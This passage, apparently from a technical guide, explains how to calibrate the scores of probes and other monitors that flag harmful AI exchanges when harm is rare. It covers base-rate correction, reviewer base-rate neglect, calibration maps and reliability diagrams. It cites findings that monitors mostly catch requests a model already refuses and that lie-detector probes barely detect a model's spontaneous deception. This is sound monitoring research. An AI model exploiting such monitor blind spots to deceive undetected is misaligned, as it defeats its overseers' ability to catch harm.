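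Three papers from the early 2000s are common references for this correction. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for adjusting a probability from one base rate to another, and called a half-and-half training set a reasonable choice when the base rate is unknown. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived an equivalent formula for any number of classes, but called it "well-known". King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, gave the version that changes only the model's constant term, which they traced to 1970s work by Prentice and Pyke in epidemiology and Manski and Lerman in econometrics.

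King and Zeng also explain why a balanced training set is a good idea. In their data on wars between pairs of countries, only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations were of pairs at war. The rare cases carry most of the information, so King and Zeng advise researchers to collect all of them if possible, and seldom more than two to five times as many of the common ones. A probe developer can follow this advice and correct the constant afterwards.

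The alternative is to weight the training examples to match live proportions. In the invented service, each harmful example would get a weight of 0.0002 and each harmless one 1.9998, and the probe's output would then need no correction. According to King and Zeng, weighting can do better when the sample is large and the model has the wrong form, but otherwise it uses the data slightly less efficiently.

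### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless cases change between training and use, while the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. For example, if 30% of harmful training examples score above 5, then 30% of harmful live exchanges must too.

King and Zeng describe a typical way to break this assumption. A researcher studying liver cancer compares all the patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. Besides having liver cancer, the patients differ from the sample in having sought care and had the right tests. A probe developer makes the same mistake by taking harmful examples from hired attackers and harmless ones from ordinary users. The probe can then learn to recognize the attackers' style, and the likelihood ratio measured on the test set will be far higher than the one in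 live traffic.

The harmful examples used to measure the TPR can also be unrepresentative. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) took 647 harmful requests and rewrote each one in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. With thresholds set for an FPR of 1%, every monitor tested caught a larger share of refused requests than of answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. For the invented service, the event to detect is the model supplying attack code, so refused requests do not count as harmful. If the operator had measured its 90% TPR mostly on blunt requests, and the true TPR on answered requests was 45%, the likelihood ratio at threshold A would be 45 and the precision 0.45%.

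For some behaviors, the likelihood ratio falls almost to 1 outside the training conditions. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested probes on deceptive answers that a model gave because of an inserted instruction and on ones it gave spontaneously. The probes separated instructed deception from truthful answers with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but for spontaneous deception the AUROCs were 0.53 to 0.72. At 0.53, a high score is almost as common among truthful answers as among deceptive ones, so it should hardly change the prior odds, yet it would still count as strong evidence under the prior correction.

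The correction is accurate only if the probe's outputs on balanced data are already calibrated, even when the classes look the same in training and in use. An over-confident probe might output 99.9% for a set of examples of which 99% are harmful. The corrected probability would then be 9%, when it should be 1%.

### Why people overlook the base rate

Reviewers who know the base rate may still ignore it, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told one group of volunteers that 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that they described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. For any sketch, the second group's odds that it described an engineer should have been (70/30)/(30/70) = 5.44 times the first group's. If the first group answered 50%, the second should have answered 84%. The average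 answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

One of the sketches, of a man called Dick, contained nothing to distinguish an engineer from a lawyer. The median answer for it was 50% in both groups. When the volunteers had no sketch, they correctly answered with the base rates, 30% and 70%. Even an uninformative sketch therefore led them to ignore the base rate. A reviewer of flagged exchanges always has a transcript and a score on the screen, and so is at risk of the same mistake.

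Medical training does not seem to prevent the error. For *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014), Manrai and colleagues surveyed 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. They asked how likely a person with a positive test result was to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test had a false-positive rate of 5%. Only 14 respondents gave the correct answer, about 2%. The most common answer, given by 27, was 95%.

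The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued that much of the difficulty comes from how the numbers are presented. They proposed natural frequencies, which are counts of cases that keep the base rate built in. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives an example with the same base rate as the invented service. In a population of 100,000, 10 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the other 99,990. The chance that someone with needle marks is addicted is therefore 10 out of 200, or 5%. The same problem is much harder when stated as percentages (0.01%, 100% and 0.19%).

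Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found in 1995 that 48% of answers were correct when problems used frequencies and 22% when they used probabilities, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023). *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage and colleagues, 2015) reports that the share of correct answers among 160 gynecologists rose from 21% to 87%. A later meta-analysis of 35 studies by McDowell and Jacobs found lower averages of 24% with frequencies and 4% with probabilities, so the format helps a great deal, but about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong.

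Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that the mind evolved to handle counts more easily because people counted events long before anyone invented probabilities. Others think counts help because they show one group inside another, such as the 10 addicted people among the 200 with needle marks, which also simplifies the arithmetic. Many people still fail even with counts. Weber and colleagues found that many of their participants converted the counts back into probabilities before calculating, and suggest that years of school mathematics had taught them to do so.

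### Axelsson's argument and the reviewer's screen

Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, make the base rate 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every intrusive record and has an FPR of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of them, precision would still be 58%. Axelsson concluded that the FPR is the limiting factor for such a system. Several detectors with published results at the time had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high for this scenario, although a few came close to the required rate.

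The argument also depends on how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson expected a security officer who sees mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them, even with time to check each one. His evidence came from studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Nobody had run such experiments in computer security. If the plant figure applies even roughly, most operators would distrust the alarms at both thresholds in the invented service, since 89% are false at threshold B and more than 99% at threshold A.

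The software should calculate the probability that an exchange is harmful and show it to the reviewer as a count. For an exchange with a raw probe output of 99%, the screen could say that about 10 in 1,000 exchanges with similar scores turn out to be harmful. It should not show the raw 99%, because most people would read that as near certainty. It also should not list the base rate, the TPR and the FPR for the reviewer to combine, because most people fail at that in any format. The screen should name the traffic and dates behind the figure, which should come from the reviewer's own queue where possible, because new and old accounts may need different numbers. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* found mixed results for diagrams, so the operator should test any chart on its reviewers before relying on it.

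The count is only a starting point, because the reviewer can read the exchange and may find decisive evidence in it. A reviewer who expects 10 in 1,000 alarms to be real should ask for stronger evidence before suspending an account than one who believes the probe is 99% sure. Low numbers could encourage the inattention that Axelsson feared. But reviewers would soon learn from experience that most alarms are false, and they would also stop trusting a screen that showed otherwise.

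### Estimating the base rate

All of these calculations need a base rate, which the operator usually has to estimate. The estimate does not have to be very precise. If it is wrong by a factor of two, every corrected log-odds is off by about 0.69, so a probability of 1% becomes roughly 2% or 0.5%. That would rarely change what a reviewer does, though an error by a factor of ten could.

The most dependable way to estimate the number of harmful exchanges is to label a random sample of traffic and count the harmful ones. A random sample of 60,000 exchanges from one day of the invented service would contain about six. Scaling that count up to the whole day would give an estimate with a standard error of about 40, when the true figure is 100. Labeling every exchange flagged at threshold A and 5% of the rest, as in the previous section, takes about as many labels but cuts the standard error to about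 14.

A second method seems to need no new labels. The monitor flags a share f of all traffic, made up of true and false alarms:

f = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

At threshold A, the invented service flags 10,089 of 1,000,000 exchanges, so f is 1.0089%. The formula gives (0.010089 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.0001, which is correct.

This answer is unreliable because it depends on the tiny difference between 1.0089% and 1%. If the true FPR is 1.05% but the operator still believes it is 1%, the monitor flags about 10,589 exchanges, and the formula attributes all the extra flags to harm. The estimated base rate is then 0.066%, 6.6 times too high. If the true FPR is 0.95%, the estimate is negative.

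Errors of this size are hard to avoid. The operator's original test included 10,000 harmless exchanges, enough to measure a 1% FPR with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. That uncertainty alone gives the estimated base rate a standard error eleven times as large as the base rate. To match the accuracy of the 60,000 labels above, the operator would need to measure the FPR on more than 60 million harmless exchanges. Those exchanges would also have to resemble live traffic. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate produced nearly twice that rate. An error of the same proportion at threshold A would make the base rate estimate about 100 times too high.

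A stricter threshold makes the method less sensitive to errors in the FPR. At threshold B, an FPR 5% higher than the operator believes makes the estimate 1.4 times too high instead of 6.6 times. The method also works well when the event is common. If 5% of exchanges were harmful, the same error at threshold A would change the estimate by only about 1%.

Saerens and colleagues described this formula as the standard method and proposed another that uses the scores. Their procedure starts with the training set's base rate and applies the prior correction to every live score. It then takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate and repeats until the rate stops changing. They tested both methods on artificial data, with a classifier trained on a half-and-half set. When the true base rate was 10%, the flag-rate method gave 18.1% on average and theirs gave 14.7%. Both were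 nearly right at 50% and less accurate towards the extremes. The lowest base rate in that test was a thousand times that of the invented service, and the procedure needs outputs that are reasonably well calibrated on the training distribution. For an event this rare, the operator should rely on the labeled sample.

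## Fitting a map from scores to probabilities

The prior correction gives the right probability only if the probe is already calibrated on balanced data, and many probes aren't. The usual fix is to keep the probe unchanged and add a much smaller function that maps its scores to probabilities. The operator fits this map on a calibration set of labelled exchanges that weren't used to train the probe. Training examples are unsuitable because an overfitted probe separates them so well that the map would assign nearly every score a probability close to 0 or 1.

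### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed the most common map in 1999, for an older type of classifier. It is a logistic regression with the score as its only input:

p = σ(a·s + b)

The fit chooses the slope a and the intercept b that minimize the average log loss, the same loss that trains the probe. Suppose the operator of the invented service fits this map on a fresh, half-harmful set and gets a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0. The prior correction then lowers the intercept to −9.21. The sigmoid alone would turn a score of 4.6 into 99%. With the fitted slope and corrected intercept, the score becomes 0.8 × 4.6 − 9.21 = −5.53, a probability of 0.4%. With a slope of 1, the probability would be 1%. The prior correction has to come after the multiplication by the slope, because subtracting 9.21 first and then multiplying by 0.8 gives 2.4%, six times too high.

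A slope below 1 means the probe is over-confident. At a slope of 0.8, each extra unit of score multiplies the odds of harm by e^0.8, or about 2.2, instead of the 2.7 it would at a slope of 1. Suppose harmful exchanges in the invented service have an average score of 8 and harmless ones −8, and both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The log-odds of harm are then exactly linear in the score, and the slope is the difference between the averages divided by the variance. With a standard deviation of 4, the slope is 16/16 = 1. With a standard deviation of about 4.5 (a variance of 20), it is 16/20 = 0.8. The slope therefore falls when the two groups' scores overlap more than expected from the probe's training. Overfitting, live traffic that differs from the training set, and errors in the calibration labels can each cause this. A slope above 1 means the probe is under-confident, which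 can result from a heavy penalty on its weights. A slope near 0 means the score is almost useless for predicting harm.

The map's input should be the log-odds score, not the sigmoid output. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested both and notes that scikit-learn, a popular software library, uses probabilities. Probabilities are a bad choice of input when harm is rare. With a slope of 1, raw outputs of 99% and 99.99% should become 1% and 50% in the invented service, but as inputs they differ by less than 0.01, so the map would give them nearly the same answer. The operator should also store the raw scores, because in 16-bit half precision the sigmoid of any score above about 8.3 rounds to exactly 1, which erases the differences between the most suspicious exchanges.

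### Temperature scaling has no intercept

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized for neural networks in 2017, fits a single number T:

p = σ(s/T)

A temperature above 1 pulls every output towards 50%, but a score of 0 still maps to 50% and a positive score to more than 50%. The exchange that scored 4.6 should get 0.4%, and no temperature will bring it below 50%, so temperature scaling can't correct the base-rate error.

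*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that temperature scaling cannot calibrate a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time. Shen tested eleven small models that stated their confidence in their own answers. One model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 69 percentage points on school science questions. Temperature scaling reduced this gap to 26 points, and Platt scaling reduced it to 3.

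Temperature scaling fits only one number, which is an advantage when labels are very scarce and the base rate is not the problem. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) calibrated language models that judge other models' answers. With 16 labelled answers from the target task, temperature scaling increased the squared error in 9% of tests and Platt scaling in 12%. Platt maps fitted on 24 answers from a different task increased it in 34%. A fifth of those maps had a slope below 0.01, which gives every answer almost the same probability.

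An operator with few labels can combine both methods by fixing the intercept at the prior correction and fitting only the slope.

### Beta calibration

Kull, Silva Filho and Flach introduced beta calibration in 2017. If q is the probe's sigmoid output, the map is

p = σ(a·ln q − b·ln(1 − q) + c)

When a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling. For very negative scores, ln q is close to s and ln(1 − q) is close to 0. For very positive scores, −ln(1 − q) is close to s and ln q is close to 0. The curve therefore has slope a at the low end and slope b at the high end, and it bends between them. Having two slopes suits a probe that is over-confident about harm but not about harmlessness.

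Estimating the extra number requires harmful examples on both sides of zero. With the invented bell curves above, only about four in 100 harmful exchanges score below zero, so the low-end slope would depend on those few examples.

According to *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024), beta calibration has an advantage over Platt scaling because it can leave already calibrated scores unchanged. This holds when Platt scaling takes probabilities as input. If it takes log-odds instead, Platt scaling can also leave calibrated scores unchanged, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

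### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the curve from scores to probabilities. It divides the scores into bins and estimates each bin's probability as the share of its calibration examples that are harmful. When harm is rare, a bin with k harmful examples has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, so getting that error down to 10% takes about 100 harmful examples per bin, or 1,000 for ten bins.

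The operator also has to choose the bins carefully. If each bin held a tenth of the hypothetical service's traffic, the top bin would contain 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges. Every score in that bin would be assigned the same average probability, even though the true probabilities range from about 0.002% to more than 50%.

Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error by averaging neighbouring values that are out of order. Suppose six calibration exchanges, sorted from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are out of order, so each gets their average, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

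Here, two examples at each end were enough to produce certainty. In general, every score below the lowest-scoring harmful example gets a probability of 0, and the top score gets 1 if its example is harmful. A probability of 0 is especially dangerous because its log-odds are minus infinity, so no later evidence can raise it.

Mishra and colleagues tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on real probes, using about 100 calibration examples to fit each map. Platt scaling reduced the average gap between probability and frequency from 34 percentage points to 13.5. Isotonic regression reduced it only to 23, and they suspect it overfitted. Even after Platt scaling, the gap stayed above 5 points in 15 of their 16 combinations of model and writing style.

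Larger comparisons also favour smooth curves, although they used tabular data and images instead of activations. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth curves beat binning. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested 21 kinds of classifier in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*. Beta calibration reduced log loss by 13.7% on average and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly. Platt scaling helped in only about half the cases, and the strongest classifiers often got worse, perhaps partly because setting aside a calibration set left them less training data. Calibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, which is a linear classifier and therefore more similar to a probe.

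### Venn-Abers intervals

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced a variant of isotonic regression after others had shown that isotonic regression sometimes calibrates badly. For each new exchange, the method adds it to the calibration set with the label 0, fits isotonic regression and reads off the exchange's probability, p₀. It then changes the label to 1 and refits to get p₁.

In the six-exchange example, suppose a new exchange has the highest score of all. Ordinary isotonic regression would give it 100%. With the label 0, the top three exchanges are pooled and p₀ is 67%, while p₁ is 100%. The width of this interval is a warning that very few examples lie behind the answer. If the monitor needs one number, *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives a formula that simplifies to

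p = p₁ − (p₁² − p₀²)/2

which is 72% here. When both probabilities are tiny, this formula returns almost exactly p₁, so for rare events the single number is close to the upper end of the interval.

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the interval contains a calibrated prediction if the new exchange and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. A calibration set breaks that condition if it oversamples high-scoring exchanges or if half of its exchanges are harmful.

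### Why a map cannot improve detection

Like the prior correction, any strictly increasing map leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. With the slope of 0.8 and intercept of −9.21, flagging every exchange with a probability above 0.4% is the same as flagging every exchange with a score above 4.6. Catching more harm at the same false positive rate therefore requires a better probe or additional information.

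Platt scaling with a positive slope, temperature scaling, and beta calibration with positive a and b are strictly increasing, so they preserve the order of the scores. Isotonic regression and histogram binning assign the same probability to some different scores, so the operator can no longer set a threshold between those exchanges. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to five, and in the worst cases to one.

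Fitting a separate map for each group can change how exchanges are ranked, because the probability then depends on the group as well as the score. In the invented service, the base rate is 0.5% for new accounts and about 0.005% for the rest. With a slope of 0.8, a score of 4.6 maps to a 17% chance of harm for a new account and 0.2% for any other.

### Which map to use

The number of harmful examples is a better guide than the size of the calibration set, because another 10,000 harmless exchanges do little to determine the curve when the set has only 15 harmful ones. The cut-offs below are rough judgements based on the errors above.

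| Harmful examples | Recommended map | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Prior correction, with the slope fixed at 1 or fitted on test examples | A few unusual cases could make a fitted slope or intercept badly wrong |
| 20 to 200 | Platt scaling on the log-odds score | It fits two numbers and uses every example for both |
| 200 to 1,000 | Platt scaling or beta calibration, whichever has the lower log loss on held-out examples | There are probably enough low-scoring harmful examples to detect a bend |
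| More than 1,000 | The same two, plus isotonic regression or Venn-Abers | Each step can have about 100 harmful examples |

These counts apply only if the examples cover all the scores that matter, not only those above an alarm threshold. With fewer than 20 examples, the operator should say that the slope is an assumption.

### Using sampling weights in the fit

If the operator sampled some exchanges more heavily than others, each one's loss gets its inverse-probability weight w. The fit minimizes

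Σ wᵢ·[−yᵢ ln pᵢ − (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Afrin and Shihab prove that, with exact weights, minimizing such a loss is equivalent to minimizing the loss on the target traffic, as long as every kind of target case could have appeared in the sample. For isotonic regression, the weights go into the averages.

Weights are useful even when selection depended only on the score. If the map has the wrong shape, they make the fit prioritize the scores that are common in live traffic. The weighted set already has live proportions, so the fitted intercept includes the base rate, and subtracting 9.21 again would correct for it twice.

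Large weights reduce the effective sample size. If the invented service labels every exchange flagged at threshold A and 5% of the rest, after 20 days it will have about 1,800 harmful examples with a weight of 1 and ten with a weight of 20. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 2,000²/5,800, so these 1,810 examples are about as informative as 690 equally weighted ones. The lower part of the curve depends almost entirely on the ten examples with a weight of 20.

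### Reporting uncertainty in the map

The fitted map is an estimate, so a reported probability should come with a range. The bootstrap is a simple way to get one. The operator samples with replacement from the calibration set to make a new set of the same size, refits the map, and repeats both steps about 1,000 times. At each score, the middle 95% of the resulting probabilities forms the range.

Exchanges from one conversation or customer are not independent, so the operator should resample whole conversations or customers rather than individual exchanges. If the labels came from separate score bands, the operator should resample within each band. Standard errors from fitting software can be far too small, because some programs treat one exchange with a weight of 20 as 20 exchanges.

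How wide the range is depends on the score as well as the number of harmful examples. For the bell curves above, with a random sample of traffic and plenty of harmless examples, the approximate 95% ranges would be:

| Score | Fitted probability | Range with 25 harmful examples | Range with 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.24% to 0.65% | 0.31% to 0.51% |
| 11.5 | 50% | 31% to 69% | 40% to 60% |

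For a histogram bin, the operator can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method for proportions that Shen also uses to bound error rates. A bin with three harmful exchanges out of 500 has an estimated harm rate of 0.6%, with a 95% range of 0.1% to 1.7%. None of these ranges accounts for systematic label errors or changes in traffic since the labelling.

### Feature activations

A feature from a sparse autoencoder needs a different map, because its activation is exactly zero on most text. The operator first reduces each exchange to one number, such as the feature's highest activation on any token. The feature is "silent" in an exchange if its activation is zero on every token.

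Silent exchanges all have the same value, so they get a single probability, which is the share of them that are harmful. The active ones get a curve. Suppose a feature is active in 20,000 of the invented service's 1,000,000 daily exchanges, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. A silent exchange then has a probability of 20 in 980,000, or 0.002%, and an active one 0.4% on average. For an active exchange with activation f, the operator could fit

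p = σ(a·ln f + b)

For illustration, a slope of 2 and an intercept b of −7.5 would map activations of 1, 3.2 and 10 to probabilities of 0.06%, 0.6% and 5%. Taking the logarithm of the activation makes sense because the scale of a feature is arbitrary, and doubling every activation would then change only b.

Ordinary Platt scaling on f would fit one curve to silent and active exchanges, although the probability may jump when the feature becomes active. With 98% of the data at zero, fitting those points could also distort the rest of the curve. Isotonic regression avoids this problem because it gives tied values one probability, but it needs many harmful examples. No map can rank the silent exchanges, since they all score zero. In this example, 20 of the 100 harmful exchanges are silent, so a monitor using only this feature can catch at most 80% of harmful exchanges unless it flags everything.

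### Rules that combine features

Some monitors require several features to be present. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognize 23 "cognitive elements" in a model's activations, such as making a threat or discussing payment tools. Operators can then write rules that combine these elements. The phishing rule, for example, requires that the model is creating content and is also either telling someone to click on something, asking for information or dealing with personal data. By default, an element counts as present when its score passes its own threshold, which Rozenfeld and colleagues set using held-out conversations.

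Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a continuous score for rules that require all of several elements. The score is the geometric mean of the elements' probabilities, which is √(p₁·p₂) for two elements. It falls if any element is unlikely, but it isn't the probability that all of them are present. If two elements have probabilities of 90% and 40%, the geometric mean is 60%, but the probability that both are present is at most 40%. Multiplying the two gives 36%, which is correct only if the elements are independent. Independence is doubtful, because Rozenfeld and colleagues found tokens with several active elements in 54% of the dialogues they examined. Even the correct probability that all the elements are present would not be the probability of harm, since a security trainer may also write a practice phishing message.

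The operator should therefore treat the rule's output as another score and use labelled exchanges from its own traffic to fit a map from that score to a probability. GAVEL's rules had an average false positive rate of nearly zero on harmless conversations written to resemble the misuse cases, but they flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. A map fitted on the first set would greatly overstate the probability of harm on the second.

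### Combining several detectors

Under Bayes' rule, a monitor can combine detectors by adding their log likelihood ratios to the prior log-odds only if the detectors' errors are independent among harmful exchanges and among harmless ones. Two probes on neighbouring layers of the same model use much of the same information, so adding their log likelihood ratios counts that information twice.

Suppose two such probes are each calibrated on balanced data, and both give an exchange in the invented service a score of 4.6. Adding the scores gives 4.6 + 4.6 − 9.21 = −0.01, a probability of about 50%. But if the second probe is a copy of the first, it provides no new information, and the correct probability is still 1%.

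A jointly fitted logistic regression avoids the double counting:

p = σ(a₁·s₁ + a₂·s₂ + b)

The fit chooses both weights together, so each detector gets weight only for the information it adds to the other. If the two scores follow normal distributions with equal variance and have a correlation of r within each class, each should get a weight of 1/(1 + r). Independent detectors therefore get a weight of 1 each, while the weights of identical detectors must add up to 1. With a correlation of 0.8, each weight is 0.56, and the two scores of 4.6 give a probability of 1.6%.

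Fitting several detectors' scores jointly can improve detection because it changes the ranking of examples, which a map for a single score does not. Anthropic uses a weighted combination of two scores in its monitor. Each detector adds another number to fit, so with 20 detectors and 50 harmful examples the operator needs a strong penalty on the weights or fewer detectors. The joint fit should use examples that none of the detectors trained on. Otherwise, the detector that best memorized its training set will get too much weight. The same model can also take GAVEL's element scores or whether a feature is active as inputs, with an extra term for pairs of inputs that matter only together.

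### Estimating risk from the model's output probabilities

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, instead train a monitor to report probabilities from the start. They stop a model after a few tokens, let it finish the reply 16 times and have a judge model label each result. If four of the 16 replies are unsafe, the training target is 25%. The monitor is a language model with up to 8 billion parameters. It learns to predict this number from the prompt and the 50 most likely tokens at each step so far, without using the activations.

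When Huang and colleagues trained a version on Qwen3-8B's hidden states (activations) instead of its output probabilities, the mean squared error rose from 0.014 to 0.089. The average gap between predicted and target probabilities barely changed, from 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points. So the hidden-state version was about right on average but much worse at telling risky replies from safe ones, which no increasing map could fix. This is one test on one model and dataset, so it doesn't show that activations are always a worse source.

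An ordinary linear probe did far worse in the main comparison, with a squared error of 0.55 on the same model and dataset. Always answering 50% gives an error of at most 0.25, so the probe's outputs were very inaccurate as probabilities. Huang and colleagues do not describe recalibrating the probe, so the comparison provides little evidence about how it would do with a fitted map.

ProbGuard also needs much more compute to run than a probe, and its targets are too coarse for rare harm. With 16 replies, the smallest target above zero is 6.25%. In one test, the judge model wrongly labelled 5.8% of safe replies as unsafe. At that rate, the average target for a harmless exchange would be about 6%, far above the 0.01% base rate in the invented service.

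## Checking the probabilities with reliability diagrams and scoring rules

A fitted map can give wrong probabilities because it has the wrong shape or depends on too few harmful examples. The operator has to check it on labelled exchanges that weren't used to fit the probe or the map. Results on the calibration set can be misleading, because there a Platt map's average probability always equals the share of harmful exchanges, and an isotonic map looks perfectly calibrated at every probability. An operator with too few harmful examples to set any aside can fit the map on four fifths of the calibration set, check it on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been used for checking.

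### Building and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots how often harm occurred against the probability that the monitor reported. The operator sorts the test exchanges into bins by reported probability, usually ten bins of equal width, and plots one point per bin, with the average reported probability on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful exchanges on the vertical axis. If 400 exchanges have reported probabilities between 20% and 30%, averaging 26%, and 60 of them are harmful, the point goes at 26% across and 15% up. If the monitor were perfectly calibrated, every point would be on the diagonal, apart from random variation. Most diagrams also show how many cases each bin contains.

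*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used a reliability diagram to compare a probe's prediction of whether a language model's forecast would prove correct with the confidence the model stated in its answer. On 3,020 forecasts, both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but they differed in calibration. The probe's points followed the diagonal, while the model's stated confidence was too high when it exceeded 50%.

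The shape of the curve helps identify the error. The table below gives the observed share of harm for three invented probes. The over-confident probe's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, and the under-confident probe's are half as large. The third probe is calibrated on balanced data, but the operator uses it where 10% of cases are harmful.

| Reported | Over-confident | Under-confident | Wrong base rate |
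|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 40% | 16% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 60% | 84% | 21% |
| 90% | 75% | 99% | 50% |

The over-confident curve is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it in the middle, and the under-confident curve is steeper. Both need a new slope. The base-rate error puts the whole curve on one side of the diagonal and needs a new intercept. *Does deep learning model calibration improve performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification?* (2021) calls this kind of curve "uniformly overconfident", so "over-confident" in a paper may mean either that a classifier's probabilities are too extreme or that they are all too high.

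Developers often cause the base-rate shape by balancing the classes in their training data. *Calibrate* (2022), a paper on a tool for inspecting classifiers, resampled its training data this way, and the predictions appeared miscalibrated. If the invented service used a probe trained on balanced data without correcting its scores, only 0.09% of the exchanges scored at 90% would be harmful, and the curve would run along the bottom of the diagram.

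### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of the diagram is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n)·|o_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, n is the total number of cases, o_b is the observed share of harmful cases in the bin, and p_b is the average reported probability. If the over-confident probe in the table had the same number of cases in each row, the gaps between o_b and p_b would average 9.8 percentage points, an ECE of 0.098. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 15 percentage points.

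A useless monitor can have a low ECE. In the invented service, for example, the monitor that always reports 0.01% has an ECE of zero. Afrin and Shihab therefore treat ECE as a secondary measure and judge calibration maps mainly by two scoring rules, the Brier score and log loss.

### The Brier score and log loss

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each reported probability p based on the label y, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², and log loss is the average of −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p), which is also the probe's training loss. Both are strictly proper, meaning the expected penalty is lowest only when the reported probability is the true one.

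The Brier score splits into three parts. If all the cases in a bin have the same reported probability, and π is the share of harm in the whole test set, then

Brier = Σ (n_b/n)(o_b − p_b)² − Σ (n_b/n)(o_b − π)² + π(1 − π)

The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration and should be small. The second, resolution, measures how far the positive rate in each bin is from the overall rate and should be large. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the test set. If a monitor always reports the base rate π, its reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, π(1 − π).

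*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives an example from rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. A leading European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, which is 0.066 for miscalibration, minus 0.044 for resolution, plus 0.244 for uncertainty. Forecasting the season's average rain frequency every day would have scored 0.244, which is better. A simple climate-based forecast scored 0.234 with a resolution of only 0.032. The weather model separated wet days from dry ones better than the climate forecast did, but scored worse because it was less well calibrated. Recalibrated on the same data, the two would have scored 0.200 and 0.212. A raw probe score can have a worse Brier score than a monitor with lower resolution for the same reason, and the total score alone would not show that a new calibration map could fix it.

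For rare harm, log loss is usually more informative. Take the invented service's bell curves from the previous section and a correctly fitted map:

| | Constant report of 0.01% | Calibrated probe | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.000100 | 0.000076 | 24% |
| Log loss | 0.00102 | 0.00042 | 59% |

Suppose a monitor raises the probability it reports for a harmful exchange from 0.01% to 1%. The new report is much more informative, but the squared error falls only from 0.9998 to 0.98, while the log loss falls from 9.2 to 4.6. However, log loss becomes infinite if the monitor reports a probability of zero for even one harmful exchange. Afrin and Shihab raised any probability below one in a million to that value before computing log loss. Averaged over all exchanges, both scores are tiny when harm is rare, so the operator should report them next to the score obtained by reporting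 the same probability for every exchange.

### Why the usual diagram fails when harm is rare

With the same calibrated map and ten equal-width bins, the lowest bin would contain about 999,870 of the invented service's 1,000,000 daily exchanges, including 57 of the 100 harmful ones. Its point would be indistinguishable from the bottom-left corner of the diagram. If the map reported 5% for 1,000 exchanges when the probability should have been 0.5%, the bin's average would rise by only 0.0045 percentage points, too little to see. The other nine bins would contain about 130 exchanges a day in total, too few for stable points.

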